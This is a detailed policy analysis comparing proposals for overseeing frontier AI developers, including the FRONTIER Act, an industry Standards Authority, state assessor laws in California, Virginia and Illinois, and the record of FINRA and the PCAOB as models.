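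Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and their working group had considered several well-known people as chief executive. The companies had not set out any enforcement powers, and they have not announced a board or a budget.

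The companies based the plan on FINRA, but it lacks the supervising agency that makes FINRA more than a trade association. No official could reject a lenient standard, and a smaller company would have nowhere to appeal a standard it considered unfair. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, made this complaint before the details were public. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him accusing the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez has an interest in saying so because he competes with those labs, but he is right that the three companies could write standards their rivals cannot afford to meet.

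Certifying auditors may become the Authority's most important task. If it decides who is qualified to carry out the audits promised under the White House pact, three of the audited companies will have created the body that approves their auditors.

The plan has the advantage of needing nobody's permission. Congress would also find it easier to put a working body with staff and tested methods under a supervising agency later than one that existed only on paper. It is harder to predict whether the companies would accept that supervision after running the body alone.

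### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, took a different approach in June with a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft would formally establish CAISI within the Commerce Department and have its director license IVOs. Every large frontier developer would have to retain an IVO, which would check twice a year whether the developer was obeying the law and had adequate safety practices. The director could order extra audits and would receive a report after each one.

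Besides the $100 million a year for CAISI, the draft would have given the centre special authority to hire technical experts, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. This authority might have eased the staffing problem that worries supporters of industry funding.

The draft was nearly 300 pages long, and its sponsors released it to collect criticism. They received a lot of it, mostly about preemption, the power of a federal law to displace state laws. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing the preemption provisions. On 23 July the sponsors introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, which displaces fewer state rules and moves the licensing of IVOs from CAISI's director to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The new bill also sorts developers into three tiers, as King explains in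 *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and development spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Also publish a safety framework, follow it, and have an outside auditor certify that it does |
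| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and development spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Also retain a licensed IVO, which judges every six months whether the framework is good enough |

In the middle tier, an audit checks whether a large developer follows its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass. Only an IVO, in the top tier, would assess whether the framework reduces the risk of catastrophe to an acceptable level.

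King supports the bill but finds a loophole in its top tier, which covers only companies that meet both a spending condition and a revenue condition. A research company that had spent well over $10 billion but had no revenue would fall outside it. The middle tier also requires revenue, so the company would have to give the government only the basic reports. King would make either condition sufficient. That could bring in a big company from another industry that had trained a single frontier model, though such a company could presumably afford an assessor.

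He also objects that the Under Secretary may raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If a model needs 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations today and a better method halves that, the next model with the same abilities will need 0.75 × 10²⁶ and fall outside the law. The bill partly guards against undercounting, because the text that Representative Lori Trahan published as *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts computing power used for fine-tuning and other later changes as well as for the original training.

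The bill contains no pre-release review. A company decides when to release a model, unless the Secretary of Commerce finds an "imminent catastrophic risk" and suspends the model's development or deployment. A public official therefore has the power to stop a model, but might first learn of the danger after release.

Fines are the other sanction. Representative Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) gives a maximum fine of $1 million per violation per day. The federal Attorney General and participating state attorneys general could enforce the fines. A violation that lasted a month would cost at most about $30 million, a small sum for a company with more than $5 billion in revenue.

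A developer would choose its own IVO. King expects competition to reward good assessors, because no developer wants one known for slow or incompetent work, though a developer may also value leniency. Besides threatening an IVO with the loss of its licence, the bill requires it to send its findings to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot have them softened before the Under Secretary sees them.

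Some critics of the draft changed their minds. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI had called the draft "net-negative as written" but called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". The House referred the bill to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) had recorded no further action by September.

### A stock exchange's listing standards

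The newest design came from the Long-Term Stock Exchange, which has asked the SEC to approve AI safety standards for the companies that list on it. Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026), a press release of 1 December, describes the two main requirements as an annual independent examination and public reporting on a company's AI risk policies and safeguards.

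This design needs no new institution. American securities law already treats a stock exchange as a self-regulatory organisation supervised by the SEC, so the exchange can propose a binding rule without waiting for Congress. The exchange's board would govern the new standards along with its other rules.

Listing standards have limited reach because they bind only companies that list, and a company can choose another exchange. In July neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed anywhere, though both were considering a public offering within a year. The strongest penalty an exchange can impose is delisting, which hurts the company's shareholders but does not take a dangerous model off the market. The standards would probably work best as a source of information, because investors, insurers and journalists could read the reports.

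### Baird's public-private commission

Zoë Baird, a former adviser to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, thinks Congress is not ready to choose among such designs. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (2026), she asks Congress to create a bipartisan commission that would issue its first report within six months. The members would be congressional leaders from the committees for technology, commerce and national security, former officials, independent experts, and representatives of the public interest and the private sector, including AI developers.

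The commission would answer four questions:

- What should the federal government do about AI, and which capabilities does it still have to build?
- What are the duties of companies that develop AI and of those that deploy it, and how should the government enforce them?
- How should developers, agencies and allied governments share information about risks?
- Which international agreements are most urgent, including with China?

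The proposed body would have no power over companies. Baird would require government safety review and independent reviewers embedded in the companies without waiting for the body's report. She does not discuss the body's budget.

Her best precedent also shows that this route can be slow. After the attacks of September 11, a private task force she helped convene took six months to produce a blueprint for sharing intelligence. The official 9/11 Commission incorporated its recommendations over the next 20 months, and they became law only after that, although agencies had begun acting on them earlier. If METR's trend held for 26 months, the combined length of those two stages, the length of task AI can do would grow about 150-fold. If Congress created a commission in January 2027, its first report would be due that July.

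### The White House pact

Six companies signed the Joint Commitment of 29 September, which does not create an overseer. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026), which calls the pact the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, notes that it does not require companies to publish their audit results.

Under the pact, a company could choose an undemanding auditor and keep a bad result private. The FRONTIER Act also relies on auditors hired by the companies, but the government would license the assessors of the largest developers and receive their findings. The stock exchange's proposal is modest, but it would make companies report publicly.

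A voluntary promise may still have legal consequences. A company that publicly promised an audit and skipped it could have to explain the discrepancy under oath. The law firm WilmerHale advises companies to think carefully before making such commitments and to check that they match what the company tells Congress, regulators and state attorneys general.

### The designs side by side

| Design | Legal form | Supervising agency | Board | Funding | Powers | Voluntary or compulsory | Status on 5 December 2026 |
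|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's Standards Body | Public-private partnership or self-regulatory organisation | Federal, but not named | Independent majority, with industry, government and open-source members | Mostly industry | Tests models; could later bar them from the US market and coordinate a slowdown | Voluntary, then compulsory | Proposal |
| Treasury plan | Independent regulator similar to FINRA | SEC, in the July version | Not announced | Unclear | Safety standards, with input from Wall Street and AI companies | Unclear | Draft order reported stalled in August |
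| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Private standards body | None | Not announced | Not announced | Standards for tests and incident reports; certifies auditors | Voluntary | Launch planned for late 2026 or early 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, successor to the Obernolte-Trahan draft | Government licensing of IVOs | Commerce Department | None | Developers retain their assessors | Six-monthly assessments, fines, emergency suspension | Compulsory | Introduced in the House, not enacted |
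| Long-Term Stock Exchange standards | Listing standards | SEC | The exchange's own | Not announced | Annual examination and public reports | Compulsory for the listed companies they cover | Filed with the SEC |
| Baird's commission | Temporary commission | Congress | Legislators, former officials, companies, public-interest groups, experts | Not specified | Advice | Places no duties on companies | Proposal |
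| White House pact | Voluntary pledge | None | None | Companies | None | Voluntary | In force, with a first deadline of 31 December |

Of the six designs, only Baird's gives seats to elected officials. Hassabis would include government members, but he has not suggested that they should be politicians. The Treasury plan and the Standards Authority have no published board, so either could still include elected officials. Baird's design probably includes them because its commission would only advise. Legislators on the commission would help work out a bill and then vote on it in Congress, but they would never have to rule on a particular model.

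### Five unresolved questions

Nguyen and colleagues accept that a body modeled on FINRA could be a reasonable answer. They list five questions that its designers have yet to settle, which are also useful for judging the other designs.

**Independence** comes first, because companies would pay for their own evaluation. Nguyen and colleagues compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers of securities paid the agencies that rated them. Public members outnumber industry members on FINRA's board, but critics worry that the public members' conflicts of interest can shift its priorities over time. The independent majority that Hassabis proposes would have the same weakness. The FRONTIER Act is even closer to the credit-rating model, since each developer picks its assessor.

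National security has no parallel in FINRA's work, because examining a broker does not produce secrets that a foreign government would want. An AI oversight body that works too closely with the intelligence agencies could become one of their branches without their legal protections. If it has too little contact with them, nobody may examine the most dangerous capabilities, and the United States might learn of them from an adversary. Hassabis's proposed link to the National Labs partly addresses this problem. The three companies have not explained how their Standards Authority, which would have no government role, would handle a finding that ought to be classified.

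Legitimacy is a problem abroad and at home. Officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo may not accept an American body with industry funding as the judge of international standards. Americans may distrust a body that tests AI for cyberattack and pathogen risks but ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. The Obernolte-Trahan draft partly addressed this second concern by directing federal agencies to collect more data on how AI affects work. The sponsors then narrowed their bill to frontier safety, which made it easier to pass but more open to this criticism.

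Access and talent limit what any evaluator can find out. Companies now grant access one release at a time, at their own discretion and under non-disclosure agreements. Under Hassabis's plan, they would keep that discretion until review became compulsory. The FRONTIER Act would give an IVO much better access, including to the developer's full operations and company records. The IVO would still have to find qualified people, most of whom work for the companies.

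**Measurement** may be the hardest of the five, since no change in the law can fix it. Benchmarks become useless once models reach the top scores, testers often fail to report how uncertain their results are, and a certificate covers a system that may change the following week. Hassabis's quarterly revisions and secret tests address the first problem. The yearly examination that the stock exchange proposes does little about systems that change after certification.

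### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) gives them 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169, and 55 Senate seats to 44, with a few races undecided. The firm expects hearings and subpoenas on how companies test models before release, as well as questions about the federal centre that the Obernolte-Trahan draft called CAISI. The administration has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Legislators are likely to ask whether changes in the centre's leadership and staff have weakened its independence.

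The designs have progressed little since the vote. The stock exchange made its filing public on 1 December, and two days later the White House and the companies set deadlines under their pact. The companies have not announced the launch of the Standards Authority.

The FRONTIER Act will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first, and a member would then have to reintroduce it. Its chances should improve with a Democratic majority, since Democrats were among its original sponsors. But the Democrats' 55 senators are five short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster, and in both houses the party is well below the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Any compulsory design will therefore need Republican votes and probably President Trump's signature.

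## State laws and the commission California dropped

Congress has enacted none of these designs, but three states passed laws on independent assessors of AI in 2026. California's SB 813 is the most useful of them for designing a mixed body, because for more than seven months the bill would have created one. Its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, proposed a commission of public officials and outside experts in January, gave businesses two seats in June, and removed the commission in August, after which the bill passed almost unopposed.

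The legislature's record of SB 813 shows four main versions. (The bill began in February 2025 as a measure on how long occupational therapists must keep patient records, and McNerney replaced the whole text a month later.)

| Version | Who would choose the private assessors | What an assessed developer would gain in court | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney General | A defence against injury claims, later softened | Stalled in a Senate committee in May 2025 |
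| January 2026 | An eight-member commission | Nothing | Passed the Senate 31–7 |
| June and July 2026 | A state agency, using criteria from a seven-member commission | Nothing at first; from July, an audit would count as evidence | Passed two Assembly committees, 11–2 and 11–3 |
| September 2026 | A state agency | An audit counts as evidence | Became law after votes of 67–6 and 37–0 |

### Private certifiers and a legal shield

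Under the March 2025 text, the Attorney General would designate one or more private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", which later versions replaced with IVOs. Each multistakeholder organization would write its own plan for certifying AI models, and the Attorney General could accept or refuse the plan but not change it. If a certified model injured someone, the certificate would protect the developer from liability unless the developer had caused the harm intentionally.

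The Senate Judiciary Committee described this as near total immunity. It gave the example of a company that buys certified self-driving software, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could hold neither the company nor the developer liable. The committee also found little to keep the certifiers honest. They would compete for developers' business and audit their own independence, and the worst penalty they would face was losing their designation. Fathom, the bill's sponsor (in California, the outside group that promotes a bill), named itself as one of the few organisations qualified to become a certifier.

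McNerney agreed to replace the shield with a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which an injured person could rebut with evidence. The committee then approved the bill 10–0, but it stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee. He revived it in January 2026 without any legal protection for developers. This solved the problem of immunity but removed the strongest reason for a developer to pay for certification.

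### Who would have sat on the commission

The January commission would have had eight members, six of them appointed by the governor. The Attorney General and the state's director of emergency services would have held the other two seats. No member could have worked for an AI company or owned shares in one, except through a fund. Whoever appointed a member could have dismissed them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Members would have received $100 for each day of work. These terms would have ruled out an engineer at a frontier developer, though perhaps not an academic.

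McNerney rewrote the commission in June. The new version gave two of seven seats to businesses that develop or deploy AI, and it dropped the ban on shareholdings and the removal protection. The governor would have appointed five of the seven. Encode, an AI advocacy group, asked that the legislature make some of the appointments so that no single branch had undue influence. At the hearing on 1 July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set out amendments that McNerney had accepted.

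| Seat | Who would fill it in June | Who would fill it after the July amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Business with more than 100 workers | Governor | Governor |
| Business with fewer than 100 workers | Governor | Governor |
| Academic who has researched AI safety | Governor | Governor |
| Civil society | Governor | Speaker of the Assembly |
| Workers | Governor | Senate Rules Committee |
| Accounting | President of the California Board of Accountancy | Governor, choosing an accountant |
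| Attorney General | Voters | Voters |

The amendments took two appointments from the governor and added one, leaving four of seven. That was still a majority, so they did not fully address Encode's concern. If the accountancy board's president had kept the seat, the governor would have had only three appointments. (The Assembly Appropriations Committee's August summary gives the governor five, but the amended text lists four.) The governor also continued to fill both business seats, while the legislature received the appointments for civil society and workers. The Attorney General, who could send a deputy, was the only elected official on the commission.

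This membership was provisional. If the legislature also passed AB 1709, a bill to create an e-Safety Advisory Commission, that commission would take over the work of writing California's AI standards.

### The case against the commission

The commission would have written two sets of voluntary standards. The minimum standards would test whether an AI system complied with state law, and the advanced standards would test whether it went well beyond that. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to write standards for medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. It pointed out that established standards organisations bring together thousands of experts over many years.

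The Chamber was right that seven people could not write all these standards themselves, but they did not need to. The bill already called for working groups, and the committee's staff suggested letting them draft standards for the commission to adopt. On timing, the Alliance for Secure AI, a supporter, replied that a standing body could keep updating its standards, whereas technical requirements in a statute might be obsolete before they took effect.

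A second objection, harder to answer, was that the Chamber could not tell whether the commission would have to follow California's ordinary rulemaking procedure, with public notice, comments and court review. The committee's staff suggested that it should. Following that procedure would have made the commission more accountable but slower, and speed was one of Fathom's main arguments for the bill. Another July amendment replaced the annual review of standards with a "regular" one, so that the commission would not be constantly reviewing its own work.

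TechNet, a technology trade group, warned of a patchwork of state rules and pointed to similar proposals in Ohio and Connecticut. But Fathom argued that states could recognise each other's assessors, as they do with professional licences, and that California's system might then become a national standard if Congress did nothing.

The Assembly Appropriations Committee expected the commission to cost tens of millions of dollars, mainly for outside experts and new staff. The agency that would house the commission had opened only on 1 July. California's Department of Technology also warned that the commission's recommendations could compete with its own, because it already advises the legislature on frontier AI under SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks.

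McNerney's amendments of 24 August removed the commission and both sets of standards. His office did not explain the removal when it announced the bill's passage. Cost seems the most likely reason, though the change also addressed the Chamber's main complaint. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, welcomed the change in a letter the next day but still opposed the bill.

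On 30 August the Assembly passed the bill 67–6 and the Senate agreed 37–0. *Legislature Approves McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, lists the Assembly vote as 53–4, probably because the office issued it that night, before some members had added their votes. In January, seven senators had opposed the version with a commission. Removing the commission probably helped win them over, but other changes may have mattered too, such as a new statement that no company has to undergo an audit.

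### The law signed in September

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September. The signed text gives the work to the Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency, which has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for IVOs. METR reported in November 2026 that the length of tasks AI can do was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would grow about 20-fold in the nearly 16 months between the signing and the deadline.

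An applicant will have to show its qualifications and describe the tests and methods it proposes. The agency must consider whether the applicant can assess a model's risks, has enough technical staff and is independent of the companies it assesses. The agency must also set out how it would suspend or end a designation. The grounds it has to consider include false statements, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity.

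The rules on **fees** changed late. The 24 August text required an IVO to have no financial, operational or management dependence on a company it assessed. Two days later, McNerney dropped the word "financial" and added a rule allowing an IVO to accept payment at market rates if neither the payment nor its size depends on the result.

The new rule prevents bonuses for favourable reports. But an IVO with few possible customers may still worry that it will lose its next contract if its report is harsh. The agency could limit such dependence, because the law requires it to consider whether an IVO keeps financial relationships from affecting its judgement.

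The working groups are the closest thing to a mixed body that remains in the law. They must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and they will help the agency identify standards and revise its criteria. The agency must then report their findings to the legislature. The groups can only advise, and the law does not specify how many members each side should have.

Each IVO must also report annually to the agency and the legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report must cover the IVO's methods and any changes to its governance, funding or application. The IVO may leave out trade secrets and sensitive security information if it explains why and keeps the full version for five years. But it does not have to report its findings. The 2025 version would have required certifiers to report their combined results and the risks they had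 observed, which would have been much more useful to legislators.

SB 813 expressly says that it does not require a company to undergo an audit, so no developer has to hire an IVO, although *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) refers to California's "new audit requirements". Failing to meet a standard also does not by itself make a company liable.

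The law may still create some pressure in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, evidence that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive. A developer could present its audit to show that it took care, and the injured person could argue that the audit missed the danger.

The Business Software Alliance fears that companies will feel obliged to buy audits in case they are sued. It asked for a sentence saying that the lack of an audit cannot establish negligence, but the final law does not include one. The pressure to buy audits may be useful, since the law gives developers few other reasons to hire an assessor. The group's objection to the word "identified" is stronger, because the law does not specify who formally identifies a standard, or how, so a court may have to decide which standards count.

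### Which comes first, audits or auditors?

The Business Software Alliance objects more broadly that the law is premature. California has no general requirement for AI audits and has not decided which uses of AI need them, so the group sees no reason to designate assessors yet. It also complains that the law doesn't require IVOs to have minimum experience or outside accreditation, and would prefer the state to rely on international standards and companies' own impact assessments.

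Anthropic, which supported the bill, distinguishes auditors, who check whether a company has the internal controls that the law requires, from IVOs, which can test the model itself and judge whether it could cause a catastrophe. In Anthropic's view, designating IVOs helps create a supply of people who can do this work before a law requires it.

The history of earlier California bills supports Anthropic on this point. Legislators removed audit requirements from SB 53 and from a 2025 bill on companion chatbots before passing both bills. In a letter against AB 1405, SB 813's companion bill, the Chamber of Commerce and three other trade groups described the AI auditing field as "virtually non-existent". The Assembly privacy committee concluded from the letter that the main obstacle to compulsory audits was the lack of rules on who could perform them. The industry's objections are circular, because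 it opposes requiring audits until the state has qualified auditors and opposes qualifying auditors until the state requires audits. Designating assessors first is a reasonable solution, because it places little burden on developers if the field is slow to mature.

AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, became law on the same day as SB 813. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), it requires the Government Operations Agency to set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. After that date, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct audits of the AI controls that state law requires. Registration shows much less about an auditor than designation as an IVO does, because an auditor mainly has to pay a fee, describe its services and list the standards it uses.

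The rules on conduct are more specific than those in SB 813:

- An auditor may not evaluate its own work.
- Nobody who was responsible for the subject of an audit at the company within the previous 12 months may take part.
- Nobody may seek or accept a job with the company while auditing it.

An earlier version would also have barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after an audit, but the final law has no such waiting period.

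The agency can remove an auditor who breaks the rules, after giving notice and a chance to correct the problem or contest the removal. Licensed accountants can meet the independence rules by following their profession's standards, and the Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reported that an earlier version of the register would cost an estimated $5 million to $10 million a year, well below the expected cost of the commission.

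### Virginia's study and Illinois's audits

Virginia legislators gave up a similar plan within two months. According to LegiList's summary, *HB 797* (2026), the original bill would have had the state's information technology agency license IVOs with help from an AI Safety Advisory Board appointed by the agency's chief information officer. The House passed a version of the bill 79–19 in February. A Senate committee then replaced the text with an order for a study. According to FastDemocracy's record of the bill (2026), the Senate passed the new text 40–0, the House accepted it 84–14, and the governor approved it on 8 April.

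The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) gave the study to the legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, with a deadline of 1 November. The commission had to consider whether anyone can measure the risks of AI well enough for such assessments, what a system of IVOs would cost, and whether licensing them is feasible. Fathom (2026) celebrated Virginia as the first state to advance the idea of IVOs through legislation, though the legislation only ordered a feasibility study.

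Illinois made audits compulsory without settling who is qualified to perform them. Its SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July, is the first state law to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 1 January 2028, a developer with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must hire an independent auditor annually. The state Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The larger penalty is less than 0.6 percent of the previous year's revenue for any developer that must be audited.

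The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs. It must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describe any important failures, assess the company's internal controls and disclose its own conflicts of interest. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency can read the reports, and developers must publish redacted versions, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's Landmark AI Safety Law to Address Catastrophic Risks*. The emergency agency will also receive regular summaries of the catastrophic risks developers find in their internal use of frontier models, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

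The Illinois law is much stronger than California's voluntary system, but its audits test only compliance, like those in the FRONTIER Act's middle tier. It also requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards, which hardly exist yet for AI, and apparently lets developers choose auditors who have no state licence.

| | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Virginia HB 797 | Illinois SB 315 |
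|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the state does | Designates IVOs | Registers auditors | Studies whether to license IVOs | Requires audits |
| Must developers have an assessment? | No | No | No | Yes, every year, if revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Public authority | Government Operations Agency | Government Operations Agency | Joint Commission on Technology and Science | Attorney General and emergency management agency |
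| Main deadline | Criteria by 1 January 2028 | Register by 1 January 2029 | Report by 1 November 2026 | Audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Main sanction | An IVO can lose its designation | An auditor can lose its registration | None | Penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million |

None of these laws creates a board where officials and private members both vote. The California and Illinois laws could still work together, because a developer that needs an auditor in Illinois might choose one that California has designated. But if California's agency takes all the time it is allowed, the Illinois audit requirement will take effect before California has designated any IVOs.

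## The record of mixed bodies in finance and accounting

Under the state laws of 2026, private assessors inspect AI developers, and three of the federal plans copy FINRA, which oversees American brokers. Finance and accounting have used both arrangements for decades. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) writes accounting rules and leaves enforcement to governments.

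### How FINRA works

A firm that buys and sells securities for the American public must register with the SEC and, in nearly all cases, join FINRA. FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) counts about 3,200 member firms and 630,000 registered people who work for them. Compulsory membership gives FINRA most of its power, because a firm it expels has to leave the business.

FINRA's staff draft a rule, usually after consulting committees of member firms, and the board approves it. FINRA then files the rule with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and approves or rejects it. The law allows the SEC up to 240 days for a disputed rule. Some routine changes take effect as soon as FINRA files them, and the SEC then has 60 days to suspend them. An AI body could use this second procedure for new tests, because on METR's trend the length of tasks AI can do would more than quadruple in 240 days.

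Discipline has more stages:

1. Examiners inspect a firm. In 2025 they carried out 970 routine examinations, choosing firms by risk, which works out at about one every three years for the average firm. They also worked on more than 6,500 examinations or investigations that had a specific cause, such as a complaint.
2. If they find a violation, FINRA's lawyers negotiate a settlement or file a formal complaint.
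3. A panel hears the complaint. A professional hearing officer leads it, and the other two members usually come from the industry.
4. The firm can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. (Some brokers argue in court that the Constitution forbids parts of this arrangement.)

In 2025 FINRA barred 187 people from the industry and suspended 235. It expelled one firm, suspended four, and ordered firms to repay customers $17.1 million. It referred 1,729 cases to the SEC, other regulators or law enforcement, since a private body can't prosecute.

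Taxpayers do not fund FINRA. Its *2026 Annual Budget Summary* projects operating revenue of $1.62 billion, about two thirds of it from regulatory fees that depend on a firm's revenue, trading volume and number of brokers. The budget assumes that FINRA will collect no fines, and according to FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*, fines do not affect staff pay. An AI oversight body could easily copy these two rules, which answer the suspicion that a regulator fines companies to fund itself.

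The industry has considerable influence over FINRA despite the public majority on its board. Member firms elect some of the industry governors, and the current chairman, Scott Curtis, is also chief operating officer of the brokerage Raymond James Financial, according to FINRA (2026). The SEC examines FINRA's budget, governance and pay. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, audits how well the SEC does this.

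### The NASD and the Nasdaq dealers

FINRA has a public majority on its board partly because of a scandal at its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which both owned and regulated the Nasdaq stock market. Dealers on Nasdaq, known as market makers, quoted one price to buy a share and a higher price to sell it. The gap between the best buying and selling prices on the market, called the inside spread, was a cost to investors. A customer who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose $250 if the inside spread was 25 cents, or $125 if it was 12.5 cents.

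Prices moved in eighths of a dollar, so the narrower spread was possible. But by unwritten convention, dealers who kept a gap of 75 cents or more between their own buying and selling prices for a stock quoted only in even eighths ($20.25 or $20.50, but never $20.375), so the inside spread could not fall below 25 cents. Dealers who broke the convention sometimes faced harassment or refusals to trade. In a 1996 report, the SEC calculated that before May 1994 dealers had followed the convention in more than 90 percent of the roughly 1,900 domestic stocks priced above $10 on Nasdaq's main list, and that about 78 percent of these stocks traded only in even eighths.

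By 1990 the NASD knew of facts pointing to the convention, but it did not investigate properly. It was also lax in enforcing rules that required dealers to honour their quoted prices and report trades on time. Meanwhile, it put much of its effort into policing the use of an automatic small-order system that market makers disliked.

The NASD's structure explains much of this. Its by-laws guaranteed member firms a majority on the board. Local committees of members set enforcement policy, judged other members and decided who could join. A Trading Committee, composed largely of market makers, developed the trading rules. A review led by former senator Warren Rudman called the committee "quite literally, a traders' committee".

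Two outside economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, uncovered the problem. In 1994 they published a study showing that prices in odd eighths were strangely rare, which suggested that market makers were implicitly colluding. Investors sued that summer. In the autumn the SEC opened a formal inquiry, and its staff reviewed thousands of hours of recorded calls between traders. The Justice Department brought its own case. According to a notice published on GovInfo, the department's complaint called the convention an illegal agreement to fix prices, although its investigators had found no sign that all the dealers had expressly agreed to it.

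The SEC also failed to stop these practices, although it had supervised the NASD since 1939 and had full legal powers. Its own special study in 1963 had described dealers who failed to honour quotes, shared customers' information and set wide spreads by committee. In 1996 the SEC acknowledged that it too was responsible for preventing such conduct.

The NASD accepted a censure without admitting or denying the findings, and reorganised along the lines Rudman's committee had recommended. Non-industry members gained a majority on its main board. One new subsidiary took over regulation and another ran the stock market, each with a board divided equally between industry and non-industry members. Professional hearing officers joined the disciplinary process. The NASD also promised to spend an extra $100 million over five years on surveillance and enforcement. It later sold Nasdaq, and in 2007 combined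 with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA.

### Lighter enforcement at FINRA

The reforms removed the members' control of the board, but brokers can still benefit from a friendly regulator. In 2025 FINRA began FINRA Forward, a programme to modernise its rules and help firms comply. FinTech Global's *FINRA loosens grip as deregulation push accelerates* reports that FINRA now examines some firms every six years instead of every four, gives them advance notice, and resolves more problems informally. FINRA also hired two outside reviewers with industry ties to examine its enforcement work.

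The number of FINRA enforcement cases has been falling. Total fines rose in 2025, but only because of a single $26 million fine against Robinhood. InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* reports that the other fines came to $50 million, 15 percent less than in 2024. Brian Rubin, a lawyer who helped compile the figures, gives several explanations other than weaker enforcement, including a rising stock market and a fall in the number of firms and brokers. The number of firms did fall, but FINRA's budget summary shows that the number of registered brokers rose every year from 2021 to 2025. FINRA's chief executive says the regulator should pursue the "right outcome" and not case numbers. Fewer cases could reflect better conduct or weaker enforcement, and case counts alone can't show which.

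FINRA cut its planned operating expenses by about 10 percent for 2026, to $1.22 billion, even though it expected its reserves to grow by $165 million. It also gave member firms $150 million in rebates on their 2024 and 2025 fees, about twice what it collected in fines in 2025. FINRA attributes the cuts to greater efficiency, which may be true, but it plainly did not make them for lack of money. At a House hearing in March, one critic called FINRA Forward a "path towards securities industry appeasement". ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA's Rulebook Revamp Takes a Beating at House Hearing* (2026) reported that the witnesses generally wanted FINRA to stay independent but the SEC to watch it more closely.

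### Inspecting the auditors

Accountants regulated themselves until 2002. Large audit firms reviewed each other every three years, while a Public Oversight Board, which the profession funded, monitored the reviews. In 2000, the profession's association refused to pay for special reviews of auditors' independence that the board had begun at the SEC's request. In January 2002, a month after the energy company Enron went bankrupt, its auditor Arthur Andersen announced that it had passed its latest review, conducted by Deloitte, one of its main competitors. That June, WorldCom, another Andersen client, admitted to a huge accounting fraud. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July, with no votes against it in the Senate.

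The act created the PCAOB as a private nonprofit corporation under close public control. The SEC appoints its five full-time members after consulting the Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve. Exactly two must be, or have been, certified public accountants, so the profession can't form a majority. The SEC also approves the PCAOB's rules and budget. Most of the money comes from a levy on listed companies, so audit firms can't withhold funding as they did from the old oversight board.

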